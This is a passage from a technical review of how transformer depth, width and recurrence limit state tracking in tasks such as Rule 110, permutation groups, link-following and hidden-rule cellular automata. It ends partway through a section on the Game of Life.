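A ring of 24 cells is also a machine with 16,777,216 states, one for each possible row. Every step applies the same map F, so repeatedly composing the latest map with itself gives F², F⁴, F⁸, F¹⁶ and F³² in five rounds.

The problem is the size of these maps. A map on three cups is three digits long, and so is any combination of such maps. A map on the ring's rows lists 16.8 million rows of 24 bits each, or about 50 megabytes in total. If the hidden layer grows as the square of the number of states, it needs on the order of nine units for the cups and 280 trillion for the ring.

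Rule 110 does have a much shorter description, its table of eight rows, but that table grows fourfold with each additional step. Rule 90 avoids this growth because it is additive, so we can describe any number of its steps by listing which starting cells enter the XOR. That list takes 24 bits on this ring. Combining steps in pairs saves depth when the description of many steps stays about as short as the description of one, and nobody knows such a description for Rule 110.

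### Shortcuts that trained transformers found

Many automata don't need even log T layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a transformer can track any "solvable" automaton with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on T. The proof uses Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 theorem that every automaton can be broken into simpler parts. A solvable automaton has only two kinds of part: counters that start again after reaching a fixed number, and memories that keep the last value written to them. A single layer can simulate a counter by averaging the inputs, as for parity, or a memory by attending to the most recent write.

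The cups are solvable because one counter can record whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd, and a second can use that record to track how far the cups have rotated. The constant-depth network can be very wide, since its width in the proof grows exponentially or faster with the number of states.

To test whether transformers learn such shortcuts, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The networks read 100 random inputs and had to output the state after each. For every automaton, with at least one of the depths tried, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy. Automata with a more complex structure needed more layers. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising.

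The shortcuts failed on inputs unlike the training data. A network that had learned parity on sequences with equal chances of 0 and 1 got worse as the share of 1s moved away from one half. Liu, Ash and colleagues suspected that it counted the 1s and had learned which counts are even only for the counts common in training. In a sequence of length 100, for example, the count almost always lies between 35 and 65, so training provides hardly any examples outside that range. When they sorted the errors by the number of 1s, accuracy was lower for rare counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped with longer sequences but did not remove the problem.

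An LSTM, which updates its state once per symbol, stayed at 100% in all these tests. High accuracy at T = 100 therefore doesn't show that a network performs 100 updates. Changing the length or the mix of inputs is a simple way to check.

### Permutations of five objects

With five cups instead of three, the automaton is no longer solvable in the group-theoretic sense. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form the group S5, and the task is to read a sequence of rearrangements and report their combined effect. Pairing can still do this in about log T layers, but constant depth is probably not enough.

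The reason is a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986 about NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs. NC1 contains all of TC0. Barrington showed how to turn any NC1 circuit into a sequence of permutations of five objects.

Each item in the sequence looks at one input bit and picks one of two permutations accordingly. If the circuit outputs 0, the whole sequence should leave every object in place. If it outputs 1, the sequence should move all five objects around a cycle. Suppose we already have sequences for two parts of the circuit, f and g, which produce the cycles α and β when their parts output 1. We get a sequence for "f and g" as follows:

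1. Run the sequence for f, which gives α if f is 1.
2. Run the sequence for g, which gives β if g is 1.
3. Run a version of f's sequence that gives the reverse of α.
4. Run a version of g's sequence that gives the reverse of β.

If f is 0, steps 1 and 3 do nothing, and steps 2 and 4 cancel. If g is 0, steps 1 and 3 cancel. If both are 1, the four steps don't cancel as long as we choose the cycles well. With α as 1→2→3→4→5→1 and β as 1→3→5→4→2→1, the steps together give 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is again a cycle through all five objects, so we can use it as a part in the next gate.

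Each gate on a path through the circuit makes the sequence at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth d gives a sequence of roughly $4^d$ permutations. If d is c log₂ n, the length is roughly $n^{2c}$, which is polynomial in n. The construction fails with fewer than five objects because the permutation groups are solvable, so repeating the four steps eventually leaves every object in place.

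Tracking S5 is therefore as hard as any problem in NC1. If a fixed-depth transformer with limited precision could track S5 for sequences of any length, TC0 would equal NC1. Whether the two classes differ is a long-standing open problem (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*). The best runs of Liu, Ash and colleagues do not show that a fixed-depth transformer can track S5 at every length, because they solved it at one length, with up to 16 layers.

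S5 is still much easier than Rule 110. If P ≠ NC, even a depth proportional to log n would not be enough for Rule 110.

### Depth against width on the same task

The log-depth network of Liu, Ash and colleagues needs different weights for each input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a network that can run a given automaton on inputs of any length with the same weights. For an input of n symbols, it repeats a single block of eight layers about log₂ n times, then applies nine final layers. Without repeated layers, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough, so 32 layers can handle at least 64 symbols and 80 layers at least 262,144.

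They then trained ordinary transformers on the even permutations of five objects, a group of 60 called A5 that is as hard to track as S5. Each network trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. The researchers recorded the last position at which a network was still at least 95% accurate and kept the best run for each size. For networks of width 512, the relation between depth d and this length n was close to

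$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

Every 4.8 additional layers thus doubled the length. The table compares this fit with what the construction guarantees:

| Layers | Permutations tracked, by construction | Permutations tracked after training (from the fit) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 18 | 8 | 132 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |

Trained networks do much better than the construction, perhaps because one layer can combine more than two permutations. But the growth per layer is about the same, since the construction needs four layers per doubling.

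Width helped far less, since doubling the width of a six-layer network from 512 to 1,024 raised the number of permutations only from 23 to 30. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about $2^{49}$ to match the 313 permutations of the 24-layer network. Of the experiments covered so far, this is the clearest evidence that a failure on long sequences is due to depth, because the memory load stays at one of 60 permutations, or about six bits, and the network has access to the whole input.

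### Recurrent models and swaps

A recurrent network with a non-linear update can track any finite automaton with one layer, because it applies the automaton's rule once per symbol. Its computation therefore grows with the sequence while its number of layers stays fixed. Adding a recurrent path to a transformer has the same effect. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that a model that carries an internal vector from each token to the next solved S5 at every length in its training range, whereas a transformer of the same depth failed at the longer ones.

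A linear model multiplies its fixed-size state by a matrix at each update, and a computer can combine these matrices in pairs. Whether the model can track permutations depends on which matrices it can form. In the DeltaNet family, the matrix is the bracket in the Gated DeltaNet update, $I - \beta k k^{\top}$. If β = 2 and k is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, this matrix swaps the first two entries of a vector and leaves the rest alone. If β is at most 1, the matrix can erase the vector's component along k but cannot flip its sign, so it cannot swap entries. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that this is why extending the range of β matters for tracking states.

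Any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps. Applying an arbitrary rearrangement at each token therefore requires either several swap matrices per token or additional layers. Merrill and colleagues prove that four DeltaNet layers can multiply a long sequence of arbitrary 3 × 3 matrices. The first three layers split each block of matrices into factors that a DeltaNet layer can apply, and the fourth multiplies the factors. They also prove that circuits only slightly deeper than log n can simulate every linear recurrent model of this kind, so such models cannot solve Rule 110 prediction in general unless P = NC.

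Stacking layers also helps simpler models somewhat. According to *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026), Mamba cannot track any group except the trivial one because its matrices are diagonal and have no negative entries. With negative entries, one layer can track parity and two layers can count modulo 4. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no number of such layers should be enough to track S5.

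Training does not always find a solution that a linear model can express. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compares models that trained on 128 permutations and then had to track 512. Its new design beat an earlier one by 21.8 percentage points on permutations of three objects but by only 1.3 points on S5, where every model's accuracy stayed low. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) attributes such failures to the part of the update that adds new content to the state. When Howe deleted this part from trained models of the smallest sufficient size, all five S5 models tracked sequences much longer than those in training. The weights already contained the correct method, so neither depth nor memory was the obstacle. This result may not carry over to ordinary language models, because Howe used a specialised design with several swaps per token.

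### Following links by doubling

Suppose each node in a list has a single link to another node, and a network has to find the node k links away from a given start. This is again a map applied k times, and doubling works as it does for automata. The network first looks up where each node's link leads. It then looks up where the link from that next node leads, which gives a two-link jump from every node. Combining these jumps in pairs gives jumps of four links, then eight, then 16. To follow 13 links, the network combines jumps of one, four and eight.

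Rule 110 fits this description too, if we treat each possible row of the ring as a node and link it to the next row. Predicting 32 steps then means following 32 links in a graph of 16.8 million nodes, which is too large to write out. In ordinary link-following, the graph has perhaps a hundred nodes, all listed in the input, so the network can do a separate lookup for each one.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version in which a string of letters determines the links. To make one hop, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. They constructed a transformer that makes k hops with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers and one attention head per layer. Trained networks matched the formula closely. On strings of 100 letters, four-layer networks handled up to four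 hops, five-layer networks up to eight, and six-layer networks up to 16. Their attention patterns also corresponded to the construction's intermediate jumps.

*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher theoretical estimate, with a maximum of between about $2^{L-1}$ and $3^{L-1}$ steps for L layers. In the paper's model, each position holds a stretch of the chain and, in each layer, can attach any earlier stretch that shares a node with it. Attaching one stretch of equal length doubles the position's own stretch, and attaching one at each end triples it. The range is eight to 27 steps for four layers and 32 to 243 for six.

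These numbers follow from rules that Tian and colleagues assume about how information moves, so they are not a limit on all transformers. Tian and colleagues also assume that a vector can hold the growing stretch. In their experiments, three-layer networks needed large vectors to do several steps in parallel. The four-layer networks of Sanford and colleagues reached only four hops, but they had a different task and had to learn every number of hops from 0 to 16 at once.

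Recurrent models cannot use doubling as easily, because they read the links in a fixed order. If the links are sorted along the path, the model can follow the whole path in one pass by storing its current node and moving on when it reads that node's link. A model that stores only its current node can follow one link per pass if the links come in the reverse order. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent model, including Mamba, needs either at least k layers or a width on the order of $N/k^6$ for an input of N tokens. This limit does not apply to a model with enough memory to store all the links.

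Merrill and colleagues tested the favourable order on graphs of up to 100 nodes, and every model learned the task, including a transformer and several linear models. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, only the non-linear recurrent network stayed nearly perfect. They say this agrees with their theory, which rules out a general solution by linear models under a standard assumption. But all the models could handle the training sizes, so the results show a difference in how well they extend to larger graphs, as with the shortcuts that broke on parity.

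### A lower bound that needs no unproved assumption

The limits on fixed-depth transformers described so far depend on unproven claims such as TC0 ≠ NC1. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves an unconditional limit for transformers whose attention runs only backwards. Earlier unconditional results covered only a single layer. For example, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that one layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is too large for it.

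In their task the prompt contains L functions as long lists of values, and the network has to apply them in turn:

$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad i_3 = z_3(w_2, i_2), \;\ldots$$

The function to apply last comes first in the prompt, and the numbers w come at the end. This order prevents doubling. A position in the list for $z_1$ can look back at $z_2$, but it cannot combine the two because it has no access to $w_1$. It would have to store a result for every possible value of $w_1$, which is more than a small vector can hold. The final position has access to the values, but it can look up only one function per layer because each lookup depends on the previous result.

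Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof by counting how much information can pass between positions in each layer. They allow unlimited computation within a position, so the proof does not have to deal with circuits at all. With L + 1 layers, a very small transformer can solve the task. With L layers, no transformer can do it if

$$H d p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of each head, p the number of bits per number, and n the length of the prompt. The number of layers must also be at most about log log n.

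These conditions exclude real networks. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. A modest layer with eight heads of size 64 and 16-bit numbers has Hdp = 8,192, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than about $10^{1000}$ tokens. The result matters because it proves, without assumptions about complexity classes, that one extra layer can make an enormous difference, but it does not establish how many layers a practical model needs.

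The limit also depends on the direction of attention. If every position can attend to the whole prompt, it has access to the numbers w, so doubling works again and a number of layers proportional to log L is enough. According to *Indexing* (2026), nobody has yet proved a similar limit for transformers with several layers and unlimited precision, even when attention runs only backwards.

For state-space models, *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) gives a bound that connects depth directly with memory. If a model with L layers has to compose K functions on a domain of size N, and K is at least L + 3, then it must pass on the order of

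$$\frac{N}{(L+1)K^2}$$

bits from one part of the input to the next. (The proof also requires K − L to be odd.) A model with too few layers can therefore still succeed by remembering more.

### Depo, where links disappear before the question

Lee and colleagues combined link-following with erasure in their second synthetic task, Depo, which comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025). The model reads the links of a single cycle in shuffled order and then answers ten questions of the form "which node is k links after this one?" A cycle has up to 75 nodes and takes up to 300 tokens. The program erases the attention cache every 75 tokens, so the longest cycles span four windows, and the cache holds none of the links when the questions begin. As in the Rule 110 task, the model can make several passes over each window before the erasure but only one when it answers.

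During training, k varied from 1 to 16. With one pass per window, the model made little progress on questions with four or more links. With two passes, it stalled on questions with eight or more. Only the model with four passes began to improve on questions with 16 links within the training budget.

The number of links the model could follow thus grew with the number of passes, but it is unclear how fast. If one pass allows two links, two passes allow four, and four passes allow eight with some progress towards 16, the growth could be proportional or exponential. We would expect exponential growth if each pass doubles the number of links. Testing eight passes would distinguish the two, since proportional growth predicts about 16 links and exponential growth up to 256. The model's exact depth is also uncertain, because Lee and colleagues give it ten layers in one place and four in another.

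Depo is in one respect a better test of memory than their Rule 110 experiment. In that experiment, the cell to be reported was set in advance, so the model could discard the rest of the row. In Depo, neither k nor the starting node is set in advance, so the model has to store the whole cycle even for questions about a single link. Specifying the order of 75 nodes takes about 360 bits, almost four times as many as the four rows of Rule 110. The single-pass model made little progress only on questions about four or more links, so a lack of room to store the links themselves is unlikely to explain its difficulty.

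But the amount worth storing depends on how much work the model leaves until it answers. It can store each link once and follow the links when it answers, which takes little memory but many lookups in a single pass. Or it can prepare tables of the nodes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 links ahead. Any question up to k = 16 then needs at most four lookups, but the model has to store five tables instead of one. The extra tables add no information, since the links determine them, but they take up space in the state. A larger state could therefore make up for a lack of depth at answer time, and a model that fails at 16 links might have too little depth or too small a state.

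Splitting the cycle into four windows connects the limits of depth and memory more closely. Each window holds only about 19 of the 75 links, so the next link after a given one is usually in another window. To build the longer jumps, the model has to read links from its state, combine them with those in the current window, and write the result back.

Errors in retrieval can also look like a lack of depth. If a model follows links one at a time and each lookup succeeds 90% of the time, it will correctly answer 66% of questions with four links but only 19% of those with 16. *Physics of Language Models* attributes the limited reasoning depth of linear models to inefficient compression and retrieval rather than to the size of their memory. If so, more passes could improve results on Depo by making each lookup more reliable, even if the model already had enough layers to follow the links.

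## Automata with hidden rules: more layers against wider layers

Lee and colleagues trained each network on Rule 110 alone, so the network could store the rule, or a table for several steps of it, in its weights. Burtsev prevented this by giving every example its own random rule. The network receives ten consecutive rows of an automaton, has to work out the rule from them, and then predicts the row t steps after the last one.

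The automaton has 20 cells. Its radius is 2, so its rule is a table with one entry for each of the 32 five-cell patterns, and there are about 4.3 billion such rules. Burtsev generated 950,000 training examples and 100,000 test examples, each with a random rule and a random first row. No test rule occurs in the training data.

Attention can reach all ten rows at any time, so a transformer cannot lose its input. It needs at most 52 bits of information from them, 32 for the rule and 20 for the last row, for any t.

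### What one step and several steps require

*Spatial Induction Heads* shows that two layers are enough to infer a rule and apply it once, for neighbourhoods of three and five cells. In the first layer, each position gathers the neighbouring cells from the row before. In the second, it finds earlier places with the same pattern and copies the value that followed. Trained networks appear to work this way, since blocking attention to the cells used in these steps lowered accuracy, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect.

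A network can repeat this procedure for every further step, which takes 2t layers. It can also work out the whole table in about two layers and then apply it once per layer, which takes about t + 2 layers. Applying an arbitrary rule to one cell needs only 32 hidden units, each of which detects when a particular pattern is present and the rule maps it to 1.

Hidden rules make it much harder to replace depth with width, because larger tables are of little use. With a fixed rule, a layer can skip a step by memorising the result of two updates for each of the 512 nine-cell patterns, but when the rule is hidden, that table is different in every example. The network could try to read it off the ten rows, but they show only 160 cases of a nine-cell pattern and its result two steps later. If patterns were random, those cases would cover about 27% of the table, and the coverage for three steps would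 be below 2%.

### Two or three layers for each step

Burtsev used a transformer with attention in both directions, four layers and vectors of 512 numbers, and measured the share of bits it predicted correctly. When it had to predict only the next row, it got 96% right. Burtsev then trained it to look further ahead in four ways:

| What the network had to do | Two steps | Three and four steps |
|---|---|---|
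| Predict only the row asked for | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| Predict the next four rows at once | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Predict the row and the rule | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| Predict the row with the rule given | almost 1 | about 0.75 |

All four networks did better when they produced the rows one at a time and read each back as input. The ten rows therefore contained necessary information that the networks could not use in a single pass.

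Predicting four rows at once helps to separate Burtsev's two explanations for the decline, too little room for intermediate rows and too few layers. Each of the four rows then has its own 20 tokens, with a vector for every cell, and the positions of the second row can read the first row from there. The network produces all the rows in one pass, so this is not the same as writing out steps and reading them back. Since accuracy at three and four steps stayed low even with this extra room, Burtsev ruled out storage and varied the number of layers instead. The table compares the number each rollout needed with the two methods described above:

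| Steps | Layers in Burtsev's networks | Matching again at each step | Working out the rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The trained networks stay close to the matching method for two steps and then need somewhat more layers than either method.

The argument that storage is not the limit holds for three and four steps, where extra layers helped and extra tokens did not. At two steps, predicting extra rows raised accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 with no change in depth, so four layers were enough. The lower score may have come from too little space for the intermediate row or too little training in computing it, since predicting four rows provides more of both.

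### Depth and width in the follow-up

Burtsev returned to the task with Ivan Rodkin and others in *Beyond Memorization* (Findings of ACL, July 2026). The paper also tests large language models on a version in words, the Handsup game. Its main small model uses the GPT-NeoX design, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, with four layers and vectors of 128 numbers. Rodkin and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of steps t and counted an answer as correct only if all 20 bits were right. Accuracy was 0.95 for one step, 0.40 for two, and below 0.25 for three and four.

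They then varied depth and width separately:

- With more layers, accuracy at one and two steps stopped improving after four to six layers. At three steps it kept rising until about 12, and at four steps it was still poor with 16.
- With wider vectors, accuracy rose noticeably between 64 and 128 numbers. Beyond that, up to about 500, there was little improvement at any t.

The wide networks had more parameters than the deep ones. In the usual transformer design, four layers of width 512 contain about 13 million weights, while 16 layers of width 128 contain only about three million.

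The comparison is also evidence about working space. If the network had failed because its vectors could not hold the rule and an intermediate row, wider vectors should have helped. The comparison resembles the second half of the two-way test, with width in place of state size. But a network that lacks both depth and working space may gain nothing from width alone. Widening a 12-layer network at four steps would have been informative.

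The scores below 0.25 overstate what the networks could do at three and four steps. *Probing AI’s limits*, the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' account of Burtsev's work, reports that accuracy there was about 20% and that the only rows the model got right were all 0s or all 1s. A uniform row always leads to another uniform row, because all its cells have the same neighbourhood. The rule's entries for 00000 and 11111 therefore determine every later row, so predicting those rows takes hardly any sequential work.

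Other examples are easy for a similar reason. In the sample that Rodkin and colleagues print in full, two rows alternate from the fourth row on. The row two steps after the last one is therefore identical to the last one, and a network could predict it by copying. Average accuracy over random rules mixes such cases with rows that keep changing. Leaving out examples that have settled into a cycle would give a clearer measure of how many updates a network can perform.

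### Why four steps took ten layers in one study and defeated 16 in the other

The two studies seem to disagree about four steps, but they differ in more than the number of layers:

| | Burtsev | *Beyond Memorization* |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Both directions | Backwards only |
| Width | 512 | 128 |
| Target in training | The next four rows | Only the row at step t |
| Accuracy | Share of correct bits | Share of rows with all 20 bits right |
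| Result at four steps | Accurate from 10 layers on | Poor even with 16 layers |

The difference in measure alone could account for much of the gap. If errors on the 20 bits were independent, a network with 95% of bits right would get only 36% of rows entirely right, and one with 90% of bits right would get 12%. In practice the errors cluster. At two steps, 80% accuracy per bit would correspond to about 1% of rows correct if errors were independent, but the follow-up found 40%. The networks were different, but the two figures would be consistent if 40% of rows were perfect and the rest had about two thirds of their bits right. We therefore can't infer much from accuracy per bit about how many rollouts a network completes.

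The training target probably matters too. A network trained to output four rows gets an error signal for each one, so it can learn the first step and build the second on it. If it is trained to output only the fourth row, computing the first one correctly does not by itself reduce the loss. This resembles the difficulty with parity, where partial solutions do not improve the prediction.

However, in *Beyond Memorization*, the four-row target did not help the four-layer transformer. Training with this target was also unstable, so the team started each t from the network that had learned t − 1. Four layers may have been too few for the target to help at three and four steps, but it had helped Burtsev's network at two.

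Backward attention is a further obstacle when the only target is the final row. Burtsev's encoder can spread an intermediate row over 20 positions, each of which can attend to its neighbours on both sides. With backward attention, as in the Rule 110 experiment, a single position has to compute all the intermediate cells it needs. For four steps, these are 13 cells after the first update, nine after the second and five after the third. At 32 hidden units per cell, the first update takes 416 units. A width-128 network usually has 512, so there should be enough, but training has to find a solution that uses most of them.

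By the same estimate, about six layers should be enough for four steps, even with backward attention. The failure at 16 layers is therefore more likely due to training than to a lack of depth. Rodkin and colleagues trained all their models for 40,000 steps with the same learning rate, which may not suit the deeper ones.

Guo and Liu found such training failures in their experiments with hidden rules, although their networks performed only one update per pass. Over three random seeds, their eight-layer transformer completed 84.7%, 69.2% and 4.1% of rollouts. A model that ignores the observed frames also scores 4.1%. Neither training the stuck networks five times as long nor halving the learning rate helped. Their larger transformers were both deeper and wider, so the result does not show whether depth or width made training harder.

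Training a ten-layer network with backward attention on all four rows, and reporting both measures of accuracy, would settle much of the disagreement.

### Can accumulated errors explain the drop?

A model that is right 95% of the time for one step will be right less often for two, even if it can perform any number of updates. If it applied its one-step method repeatedly and the errors were independent, it would reach the following accuracy:

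| Steps | Expected from repeated one-step errors | Measured in one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.86 | below 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.81 | below 0.25 |

The measured values are far lower than they would be if the network applied its one-step method several times with small errors. In most cases, therefore, it fails to apply the method a second time.

The calculation assumes that the later rows are as easy as the first. They could be harder if they contained patterns absent from the ten rows, because the answer would then be impossible to determine.

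### Can gaps in the observed rule explain it?

Burtsev chose ten rows with this problem in mind. If patterns appeared at random, it would take about 129 of them on average to see all 32 (the coupon collector's problem), or 6.47 rows at 20 patterns per row. In the experiment, next-row accuracy stopped improving after eight rows.

Ten rows contain nine transitions, so they show the result of 180 patterns. If the patterns were uniformly random and independent, the expected number of missing entries would be

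$$32 \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^{180} \approx 0.1$$

About one example in ten would lack an entry. The missing entry would matter for about 5% of next rows and about 10% of four-step rollouts. Random guessing would get half of these right, so the best possible accuracy would fall only from about 97% for next rows to 95% for four-step rollouts.

Real rows are not uniformly random, and more entries are missing. Rodkin and colleagues mention that in many examples some of the 32 patterns never appear. Their printed sample starts repeating so early that it shows only 27. The five missing entries do not matter there, because the future rows repeat the same patterns, but missing entries could matter in other examples.

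Missing entries can reduce accuracy. Guo and Liu show their networks 448 transitions for a rule with only 18 entries, but some situations make up only about 0.2% of cells. Without filtering, a third of the rollouts would require an entry that the network had not seen. A model with hand-set detectors for the correct method solved every rollout whose entries were all visible, but only 80.3% of an unfiltered sample. Guo and Liu therefore removed rollouts with missing entries from their main tests, as *Spatial Induction Heads* also did.

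Two other results in *Beyond Memorization* show that missing entries are not the main problem. Given the complete rule along with the ten rows, the network predicted the next row almost perfectly, but at two to four steps it did about as badly as without the rule. Networks that wrote out every intermediate row were more than 90% accurate up to four steps using the same ten rows, so those rows contained enough information in at least nine cases out of ten.

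A network that is given the rule doesn't have to infer it, so rule inference can't be the bottleneck. But the two studies disagree about two steps. Burtsev's four-layer network handled them almost perfectly when it had the rule, while the later model failed. With the rule given, a network needs only about three layers for two steps, one to fetch the cells and the rule and two to apply it. The later model's failure at two steps therefore looks like a problem with training or with backward attention, while a lack of depth is more plausible at three and four steps.

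The two studies also disagree about whether it helps to make the network predict the rule. In Burtsev's experiment, this raised accuracy per bit at three and four steps from about 0.75 to 0.85. Rodkin and colleagues found no such benefit for longer rollouts. A gain of ten percentage points per bit can easily disappear when a prediction counts as correct only if the whole row is right.

### More passes through the same four layers

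Rodkin and colleagues also tried to deepen the four-layer network without adding layers. One method was adaptive computation time, which lets the network decide how often to repeat a layer. After pass number i, a small unit calculates a halting weight from the current vector $h_i$:

$$p_i = \sigma(W h_i + b)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The layer stops once the weights add up to almost 1 and outputs the average of the vectors from all passes, weighted by the $p_i$. A penalty during training discourages unnecessary passes. With at most four passes per layer, the signal can go through up to 16 layers in sequence.

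This improved the transformer's accuracy at two steps but not at three or four. The reported gain was about one additional step. In another experiment, a single model handled all four values of t, with a special token indicating which row to predict. The plain transformer got 32% of rows right at two steps. The recurrent-memory model got 43%, and adding adaptive computation raised this to 85%. At four steps, no version got more than 25%.

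To test whether choosing the number of passes mattered, the team also ran every layer exactly three times. When the target was only the final row, the transformer with fixed passes did better than the adaptive one at two and three steps. When the target was all the intermediate rows, the adaptive one did better. The first result suggests that the benefit came mainly from extra sequential computation.

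Separate layers worked better than repeated ones. A 12-layer transformer had a higher overall score than all the versions that repeat four layers, with either adaptive or fixed passes. The paper calculates this score by adding up the accuracies at two, three and four steps. Three passes through four layers also take a signal through 12 layers, so depth alone does not explain the difference. The 12 separate layers have three times as many parameters, and each can specialise, for example in inferring the rule or in applying it.

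### Rewards and written steps

The other two methods let the network generate extra tokens before its answer. One was reinforcement learning. The team trained a transformer that could already predict one step with GRPO, which generates several answers and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. The reward was the share of correct tokens in the final row, and the training did not specify what the extra tokens should contain. The model learned to predict three steps ahead. Ordinary training from the same starting point, without extra tokens, did not achieve this.

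When the team trained the network to write out every intermediate row token by token, it was more than 90% accurate up to four steps, the longest rollout in the experiment. To get four successive rows right that often, it must have predicted each one correctly about 97% of the time.

| Method with a four-layer transformer | Longest successful rollout |
|---|---|
| One pass | 1 step |
| Adaptive computation time | 2 steps |
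| Reinforcement learning with free tokens | 3 steps |
| Training to write out every row | 4 steps, the most tested |

Each generated token can draw on the results of earlier passes, so the number of sequential operations grows with the text. A network that writes out every row only has to perform one update at a time. But the text also stores the intermediate rows, and training on them teaches the network how to compute each one. Writing out the steps could therefore help because the network lacked depth, working space or training signal. The experiments with extra layers and wider vectors are better at distinguishing these explanations.

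Reinforcement learning provides the space and the additional passes but no correct intermediate rows. It still reached three steps, which suggests that the network can go beyond one step without copying a given procedure. It is unclear why it stopped there. The reward gives partial credit for every correct bit, so a model can get a fair amount of reward by predicting the more common value, and the reward may do little to encourage a longer calculation.

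### A recurrent memory that also adds depth

The recurrent-memory model, the Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT), reads the rows in segments of two and passes a memory from each segment to the next. Among four-layer designs without adaptive computation or written steps, it is the only one that Rodkin and colleagues credit with reaching two steps.

We can't conclude from this that the transformer had too little memory. The transformer had access to all ten rows anyway, and ARMT's memory brings additional sequential steps with it. The paper estimates the available depth as follows, where L is the number of layers, N the length of the sequence and S the length of a segment:

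| Model | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Mamba | L |
| ARMT | L + N/S |
| LSTM | L + N |

With ten rows in segments of two, ARMT processes about five segments. Most of this extra depth comes before the last row arrives, so the model can use it to work out the rule but not to update that row. It has only the final segment for the t updates. This could explain why ARMT gained a step but did not go much further, since a transformer has to both infer the rule and compute the updates in the same four layers.

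Rodkin and colleagues give a related explanation, that reading in segments forces ARMT to keep the rule separate from the current row. One of their own results makes this less convincing, because ARMT predicted the rule less accurately than the other designs when they trained the models to output it as well.

### Why the LSTM and Mamba results remain ambiguous

The LSTM and Mamba networks also predicted the next row well, though the LSTM was slightly less accurate than the others. Neither network managed longer rollouts, with or without adaptive computation. Rodkin and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks in the hidden states are the likely cause.

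The models are unlikely to be simply short of memory. A recurrent model has to store the rule before it reads the last row, which determines which entries of the rule it will need, so it needs roughly the same 52 bits for one step as for four. Mamba's state has 16 numbers per channel, so four layers of at least 128 channels hold at least 8,192 numbers. Because both models succeed at one step, they must already retain most of what longer rollouts require.

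The networks may still store the rule in a form that is hard to use repeatedly. Reading one entry to predict a cell is easier than reading several entries, combining the results into a new row and looking up entries again. Such a bottleneck would be in working space and access, so a test of how many bits the state can hold would not detect it.

Mamba could be failing for the same reason as the transformer, since the number of layers limits the depth of both. The LSTM can take far more sequential steps, but it takes a large share of them before it has read the whole last row. The paper did not vary the size of either model's state, so its results do not show whether depth or memory is the limit. Testing larger states on two-step prediction, and asking the models to repeat the last row and list the rule, would show whether they lack memory capacity, access to the stored information, or enough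 sequential updates.

A second task in the same paper separates them better. The models read up to 40 elements of a group and report the product so far after each one, as in the permutation tasks. All three groups tested have 60 elements, so a model needs to remember only about six bits, however long the sequence is. The transformer and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while ARMT needed one or two and the LSTM only one. The LSTM's state was large enough for this task, and its recurrence supplied the sequential steps. It can make one update as each element arrives, whereas in the automaton task all the updates have to happen after the last row has arrived.

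## The Game of Life: networks deep enough in principle that fail to learn

The 16-layer networks that could not predict a hidden rule four steps ahead probably had enough layers, but that is only an estimate. For Conway's Game of Life, we can write down the weights of a small network that computes any given number of steps exactly. If a network with the same architecture fails to learn the task in training, a lack of depth cannot be the reason.

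### One step in two layers

The mathematician John Conway created the Game of Life in 1970. It is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell is alive (1) or dead (0) and has eight neighbours. At the next step, a cell with exactly three live neighbours is alive, a cell with exactly two keeps its value, and every other cell is dead.

Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, restate this as two conditions. A cell is alive at the next step if the 3 × 3 block around it contains at least three live cells and the cell itself has at most three live neighbours. A network therefore only has to count live cells and compare the counts with two thresholds. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, give weights that do this. If s is the number of live neighbours and c the cell's own value,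 their network computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.1c - 3), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 2), \qquad c_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 10a)$$

The value b is positive when the block contains at least three live cells. If there are too many neighbours, a is positive too, and ten times a outweighs b:

| Live neighbours | Dead cell: a, b, result | Live cell: a, b, result |
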